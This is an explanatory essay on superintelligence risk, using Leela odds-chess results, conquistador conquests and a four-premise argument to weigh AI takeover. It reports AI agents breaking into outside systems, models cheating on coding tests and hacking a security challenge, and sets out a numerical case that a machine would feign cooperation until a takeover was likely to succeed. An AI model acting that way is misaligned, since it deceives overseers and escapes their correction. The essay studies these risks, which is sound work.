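In the most recent games with reported results, from March 2026, Leela starts without its queen and the human starts without only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Grandmasters and international masters (the next title down) played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second a move. Only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won more games than he lost, 20 to 14.

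People do much better when they have time to think. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played eight slow games against the chess engine Leela, which played without a knight. He won two, lost one and drew five. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports that in fast games another grandmaster, Liang, lost six and drew four, but in longer games he won one and drew three. Leela moved within a second or two even in Benjamin's slow games, because a much longer search would have made it play worse.

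*Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describes an event in Israel that provides the best evidence about slow games that Leela starts without a rook. Its opponents had an average Elo rating of 2166 and had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela won 18 games, drew eight and lost five. At this pace it could probably have scored evenly against players rated about 2320, compared with about 2900 in fast games, so the extra thinking time was worth nearly 600 rating points to the humans.

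| Leela starts without | Fast games | Slow games |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | Beats the best players in the world easily | About level with a grandmaster rated 2600 |
| A rook | Scores 75% against players in the world's top 50 | About level with an international master rated 2400 |
| A queen | About level with an international master | No good data, but probably level with a club player |

The slow-game figures for a knight and a rook are the project's own estimates. The figure for a queen, somewhere around 1800, assumes that thinking time is worth as much without a queen as without a rook.

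If the best programs would rate about 3600 at normal chess, starting without a knight cancels a rating lead of roughly 1,000 points in slow games, and starting without a rook cancels roughly 1,200. The best humans, rated around 2800, should therefore beat the program Leela in a slow match if it starts without a knight. In fast games, they lose to Leela even when it starts without a rook. The amount of material that superhuman skill can offset therefore depends partly on how long the weaker player has to think.

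Leela wins by keeping the position complicated until the human makes enough mistakes. At the Israeli event, nobody beat Leela when it started without a rook unless their moves scored at least 97% for accuracy, and some players lost with scores above 90%. Trading pieces leaves Leela fewer ways to complicate the game. In a discussion of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone who had played only about 15 normal games describes beating Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. It took them nine games, including a stalemate, and they won by trading pieces until Leela had almost none left.

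*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* recommends these games to people who feel that structural advantages always beat intelligence in a conflict. The games are good evidence against that view, but chess favors the machine in several ways. Its rules never change, both sides can see the whole board, and the human can't call for help. Leela's developers could also test it repeatedly against programs trained to play like human grandmasters, while a machine trying to seize power would have no comparable way to practice against humanity.

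### Small forces that conquered empires

History has no experiment as clean as a chess match, but it does have contests with allies, broken promises and incomplete information. Daniel Kokotajlo, in a 2020 essay for AI Impacts, described three small European forces that won control of places with vastly larger populations:

- **Hernán Cortés** landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he had overthrown the Aztec empire of several million people.
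- **Francisco Pizarro** entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He kidnapped the emperor at a supposedly peaceful meeting and gave orders through him. The Spanish spent the next forty years putting down rebellions.
- **Afonso de Albuquerque** usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. By 1513 he had captured several of the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, although some of his opponents had more cannons than he did.

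Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region with technology and cunning only somewhat better than its opponents'. He doubts that weapons alone explain such conquests. He thinks that if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors and taught them to use it, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. He suggests that the Europeans also had more experience with such conquests. The Spanish had already taken the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for a century.

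If so, the conquerors' advantage came from what they had learned, as Henrich would expect, and there is no reason to think they were more intelligent than the people they conquered. Kokotajlo says only that greater intelligence might give a machine the same benefits as experience.

Many historians give disease much more credit. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, part of a history textbook, says smallpox did as much as Spanish weapons and strategy to let Cortés take the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán. In Peru, smallpox apparently arrived before Pizarro and killed the emperor and his heir, which led to a civil war between two of the emperor's surviving sons. Europeans also failed to conquer most of Africa until the late 19th century, when they had quinine to protect them from malaria.

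Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached Tenochtitlán only after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and fled the city, and that it killed his local allies as well as his enemies. Disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. Kokotajlo also argued that even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90%, they would still have been far stronger on paper than the Spanish. A critic answered that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people keeps less than a tenth of its strength, because nobody is left to give orders or bring in the harvest.

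The critic is right about how societies collapse, but the 90% population loss happened over roughly the first century after contact, and Cortés's campaign lasted only two years. Smallpox made his victory much easier, but it doesn't explain how he survived long enough to benefit from it.

Cortés's local allies explain more of his victory. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés attacked Tenochtitlán in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so the Spanish made up about 1% of the army. Historians such as Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), stress how much of the fighting local people did. The Tlaxcalans, his most important allies, had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, having been at war with them for decades. In Lanchester's terms, the Spanish never had to face the combined strength of Mexico.

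Kokotajlo counts the Spaniards' skill at winning allies as part of his point. The Spanish later broke their promises to these allies and ruled over them too. But an outsider can win allies this way only where people already hate one another enough to accept an outsider's help. The conquests are therefore good evidence that a small group can take over a divided society, but weak evidence that it can take over a united one.

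The examples also leave out failures. Kokotajlo says the conquerors did not have many failed attempts for each success, but in 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four survived. Cortés had already defeated Narváez in 1520, when Narváez led a Spanish force to arrest him. Albuquerque himself failed to capture Aden, the port guarding the entrance to the Red Sea. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said he had since read some history books and his overall opinion had not changed.

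Kokotajlo's version of an AI takeover follows the same pattern. He pictures one group of people with AI advisers defeating another group, rather than a war between people and robots, with the advisers eventually giving the orders. A commenter on his essay asks why small groups so rarely take over countries today, and suggests that powerful countries might punish anyone who tried. Moctezuma, the Aztec emperor, had no such countries to turn to, and he did not know what had happened on other islands and coasts where the Spanish had landed. Modern governments would have more warning, but they would still have to agree on how to respond.

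## From room above humans to serious concern

A limited advantage has sometimes let a small group take power over a much larger one, but that is only one part of the case for worrying about superintelligence. The whole argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. **Headroom.** In some abilities that bring power, such as science, engineering and breaking into computers, it is possible to do much better than the best humans.
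2. **Reach.** People can build machines that do so.
3. **Power.** With that advantage, the machines or the people who control them could prevail over everyone who opposed them.
4. **Aims.** The aims of the machines, or of the people who control them, might conflict with everyone else's.
5. **Conclusion.** Superintelligence is therefore a serious concern.

None of the four premises requires unlimited intelligence. On the invented scale where the best humans are at 100, all of them could be true with intelligence capped at 500, or even at 150 if a lead of that size were enough to prevail.

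The same is true of the best-known versions of the argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version. Carlsmith's premises are that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals and will have strong incentives to do so, and that systems with the right goals will be much harder to build than faulty ones that look good enough to use. The remaining premises are that some of the faulty systems will seek power, that humanity will eventually lose all control to them, and that this loss will be a catastrophe. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) does begin with a claim about limits, but only that there is no ceiling at the human level.

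Evidence of headroom answers Kelly's question about whether humans are the limit, but it doesn't support the other premises. Suppose someone gives each of the four premises an even chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all four are true is then about 6%, and becoming certain about headroom raises it only to 12.5%. Kraus's Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions that the book leaves open, none of which is about how high intelligence can go: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system.

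The premises also have to be true of the same abilities. Mathematical ability can go far beyond the human level, but a machine that was superhuman only at mathematics would still need a way to use its theorems to gain power, such as breaking the codes that protect banks.

### Whether machines can get there

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, moved its estimates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. By this they mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Such a system would be at least modestly superhuman.

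Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI is speeding up progress to about 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an effect this large by November was less than 4% even under their most aggressive model.

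A forecast that moves this far because of one report could also move back. The group's methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use recent figures from the same company. The group has also predicted progress too fast before. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with their own earlier scenario and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

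Most other forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts less so. Only AI company leaders tended to be too optimistic. Todd reckons that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

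Progress could still stall before machines pass the best humans, for several reasons:

- **Computing power runs short.** MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the largest training runs can grow another 10,000-fold before they meet limits such as the supply of electricity. At the growth rate they report, 4.5-fold a year, that would take about six years.
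- **Each improvement costs more than the last.** Second Thoughts suggests that the number of possibilities to consider may grow so fast that getting far beyond a talented human becomes extremely expensive.
- **People decide to stop.** Companies could agree to a pause, or governments could impose one.

A stall for any of these reasons would make the 2027 forecast wrong, but the premise about reach doesn't depend on a date. If such machines arrived in 2060, people would have more than thirty years to prepare, and the rest of the argument would be unchanged. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), who sympathizes with the skeptics, makes a similar point in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He thinks the skeptics' best arguments show at most that believers in imminent superintelligence are wrong about speed and scale, not about the direction of progress.

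### Whose aims

The usual reason to expect a machine to seek power is that power helps with almost any goal. For example, a robot can't fetch coffee if someone has switched it off (adapted from Tarsney, 2025, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which takes the example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell). Money, computers and allies also help with nearly any task. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence.

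Thorstad replies that wanting some power is very different from wanting enough to ruin everyone else. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument works only if machines care so little about people that they would accept humanity's permanent loss of control in order to get what they want.

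Thorstad accepts that machines will often have slightly wrong goals. A system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would have a wrong goal but would hardly be a threat. In Russell's more alarming example, a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumors to speed up its drug trials. When Thorstad proposed this plan to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, it refused on moral grounds.

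The refusal is good evidence that a machine can understand ordinary morality, so nobody has to list every exception in advance. It is weaker evidence about how a machine would act, since a con artist can also explain why fraud is wrong. During tests in 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into outside organizations' computer systems while pursuing their tasks. This is far from an attempt to rule the world, but it suggests that capable systems do not reliably stay within limits. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers the argument from instrumental convergence credible but not established, which seems fair.

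A machine's behavior may also depend on how much power it could get. Tarsney argues that a good chance of near-absolute power would tempt most agents that choose whatever has the best expected result, almost regardless of their goals. The exceptions are agents that already expect to do very well, or that would lose a great deal by trying. In a world of many strong rivals, where nobody can hope for near-absolute power, we can predict much less about what a machine will do from the usefulness of power.

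Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine values continued work under human control at 0.6, complete control at 1, and being switched off at 0. Trying to seize control is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60%. A modestly superhuman machine with a 10% chance would cooperate, and a vastly superhuman one with a 95% chance would not, though both have the same goals. Good behavior from a weak machine is therefore poor evidence of how a much stronger version would behave.

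The premise about aims can also be true if machines have no aims of their own. MacAskill and Moorhouse list a takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from a takeover by AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discuss the possibility that one country could use superintelligence to dominate all the others. This half of the premise needs little defense, because many people in history have sought power at others' expense. Making machines perfectly obedient would not help, because an army that never refused an order would make a dictator more dangerous.

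### What makes a concern serious

A concern can be serious even if the feared event is unlikely. Most houses never burn down, but their owners buy insurance. On average, a 1% chance of losing all eight billion people alive is as bad as the certain loss of 80 million, roughly the number who died in the Second World War.

Someone who gave each of the four premises a 50% chance would put the danger at about 6%. Lowering one of those chances to 5% would still leave a danger of about 0.6%. For comparison, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for reactors is one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of operation. Some experts' estimates for AI are far higher. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, as saying that a 10% chance of human extinction within 20 years is a reasonable number, and on another occasion as putting the threat above 50%.

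In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call extinction the most likely result of rushing to build AI smarter than people, so their argument does not rely on small probabilities. They do not claim complete certainty.

Critics object that this reasoning would also justify absurd conclusions. Suppose a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to destroy the world if you refuse. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if the loss is large enough, multiplying it by even a tiny probability implies that you should hand over the wallet. The stranger can also answer any doubt by threatening something worse. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

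In a 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson offered a useful test for such cases. He imagined a company called UberTool whose plan, if it worked, would let it dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince anyone that the company had even a tiny chance of such gains, since that chance might be enough to tempt an investor.

The stranger fails this test because the only evidence for the threat is the threat itself. There is more evidence for the danger from superintelligence. Machines have already surpassed the best humans in some fields, large companies are trying to extend this to the rest, and small groups have occasionally conquered large societies. Someone who examines this evidence and still puts the danger at one in a billion can reasonably ignore it, but so much confidence would be hard to justify. Williams says that extraordinary claims need extraordinary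 evidence, but also that skeptics have no conclusive argument, so the possibility that the skeptics are wrong should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

Delaying advanced AI could also cause large losses. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in 30 million more deaths. A serious concern is therefore a good reason to study a danger and spend money on reducing it, but it doesn't settle which policy is best.

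### What depends on the size of the gap

The argument might work for modestly superhuman machines, or only for vastly superhuman ones. The two would call for different preparations.

| | Modestly superhuman | Vastly superhuman |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of events | Perhaps a century of technical progress in a decade | Possibly faster, but still limited by experiments and construction |
| Warning signs | Failed attempts to gain power are possible | The first attempt might succeed |
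| Checking the work | Experts can follow much of it, given time | People can check only what a test or a program can confirm |
| Human coalitions | Could decide the outcome | Might make little difference |
| Promised benefits | Probably most of them | Whatever remains that needs deeper thought |

Events could move very fast even if AI were not vastly superior to humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years once AI can replace human researchers, because AI's total research effort is growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort is growing by less than 5%. If the last century had happened ten times as fast, they write, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that if they had been forced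 to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

According to Rendall and colleagues, skeptics reply that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production. These steps would slow the building of power stations much more than the spread of a new computer virus, so governments might face some of the dangers well before they saw most of the benefits.

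**Warning signs.** Second Thoughts expresses the hope that the modest stage will bring "wake-up calls", incidents serious enough to make people act but still recoverable. Ord warns that rapid self-improvement could remove this chance, because each new model would be so much more capable than the last that people would have no time to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones.

In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any warning will be clear, and say people have already had plenty of warnings. They mention Claude models that cheated on coding problems and an OpenAI model that won a security challenge by hacking. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on LessWrong, attributes part of the public's patience to the contrast between the harm AI does now and the harm it might do later.

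A patient machine might give no warning at either stage. In the invented example above, the modestly superhuman machine cooperates because its chance of success is too low, so its owners would see only a helpful assistant. Warnings would more likely come from machines that misjudged their chances or expected a newer model to replace them soon.

An expert could ask a modestly superhuman engineer to explain a bridge design and might still catch a mistake. If the engineer were vastly superhuman, the expert would have to rely on tests. Testing can be enough in some cases. For example, a program could check a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if a machine found one. But no program can check a military plan, and trying one out may be too dangerous. Even modestly superhuman machines could produce more work than people can check. If a machine produces a hundred designs a day and an expert needs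 a week to check one, people will use most of them unchecked.

**Coalitions.** Against a modestly superhuman machine, people would have numbers, factories and control of the electricity supply, and they could use other AI systems of similar ability. These advantages depend on people acting together. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China would encourage both to neglect safety, and might end with humanity losing control of AI. They think a machine could be as far above people as people are above field mice. Even a united humanity might have no defense against such a machine, so countries would gain most from cooperating before any machine reached that level.

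**Benefits.** MacAskill and Moorhouse describe much longer healthy lives and enough wealth to give everyone a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy. It is unclear how much of this requires AI far above the human range. If Amodei is right that even a far greater intelligence would have to wait for experiments, AI modestly above the human range would provide most of the medical benefits, and going further would add much more danger than benefit. If deeper thought could replace most experiments, stopping there would lead to many deaths that more intelligent AI could have prevented.

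### How long the modest stage would last

The difference between the two kinds of machine matters less if one quickly leads to the other. MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, argues that AI is unlikely to stay near the level of the best human scientists for long. Within about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Engineers can also give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting more chips, and an intelligence explosion could further shorten the time AI spends near human level. On this view, the stage of modestly superhuman machines may be over before any plans made for it take effect.

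Go is a favorable example, because a program can play millions of practice games on a computer. The same stage lasted longer in chess. In 2002, five years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, Vladimir Kramnik, who had since taken Kasparov's title, still drew an eight-game match with a leading program. Abilities that require practice in the outside world, such as running a company, might take longer still.

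Second Thoughts predicts that the modest stage will last for years, if not decades, because AI research involves a lot of routine work and has to wait for hardware. During that time, people could practice managing machines that were smarter than them in some ways but not yet beyond their understanding. The essay was written when GPT-4 was new, and AI has since progressed faster than it suggested. The AI Futures Project's original scenario allowed about a year for AI to go from automating all programming to superintelligence. At 65% of that pace, it would take about a year and a half.

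How people prepare for this stage depends on how long they expect it to last. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, those who expect slow progress should worry less about getting every technical detail right in advance and more about being able to influence governments and companies. But a short stage is also a reason to prepare early. A law that takes two years to pass can't help during a stage that lasts six months unless legislators start well beforehand.

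People can also try to make the stage last longer. Lifland and colleagues, who expect rapid progress, want the whole industry to pause and governments to reach an international agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centers and chip production among democratic countries now, so that no small group can easily seize power later. They think some agreements, such as power-sharing deals, are possible only before an intelligence explosion begins.

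### Talk of godlike machines

Some critics think that warnings about superintelligence do harm whether or not such machines are possible. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that talk of an all-surpassing machine serves the companies trying to build it, because their leaders can present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, who need enormous investment and little regulation. Meanwhile, the public hears less about people AI already affects, such as warehouse workers whose every movement is monitored by an algorithm. He complains that governments set up task forces for hypothetical future systems while the laws that protect those workers fall behind.

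O'Sullivan gives a good reason to distrust the companies' predictions, but not to think the danger is imaginary. Firms that sell smoke alarms profit from people's fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Hinton and many other people who warn about AI do not run AI companies, and some of them want to ban the product. Guarding against future dangers also need not come at the expense of addressing present abuses. A law that protected employees who report wrongdoing at AI companies would help with both.

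The language itself can cause confusion. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump argued for renaming advanced AI "super intelligence." Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, says that terms like this misdirect public concern and derail policy, and that both panic about rogue minds and utopian hype depend on them. If officials use the same word for a customer service chatbot and a machine that could defeat humanity, they will find it hard to write a law that distinguishes between the two.

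Narayanan and Kapoor object to the idea of superintelligence as well as the word, calling it "incoherent as usually conceptualized" in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their proposal to replace the vague notion of intelligence with two others, capability and power. A system can be very capable and still have little power if people control what it is allowed to do. The argument in premises already includes this useful distinction, since headroom is about capability and a separate premise is about power.

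Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about policy is harder to answer. They think that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, one that spreads over decades as electricity did. For example, a law that let only three companies build advanced AI might make a rogue machine less likely, but would also leave everyone dependent on those companies. They would rather reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient, able to recover from many kinds of failure. For instance, it would be worth protecting hospitals and power grids better against hackers, whether the hackers were people or machines.

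Such measures would help most against modestly superhuman machines and might be useless against vastly superhuman ones. This is one reason the two sides find it hard to compromise, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) acknowledge in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* when they compare their view with the AI 2027 scenario. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether AI will have made the labor market unrecognizable by 2035, but argues that the more important question is whether AI might change human life more than any earlier technology.

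Narayanan has since stated the limits of the theory more precisely. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), he said the theory holds unless something such as self-improving AI breaks the pattern of earlier technologies. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. Lifland and colleagues expect the pattern to break in 2027.
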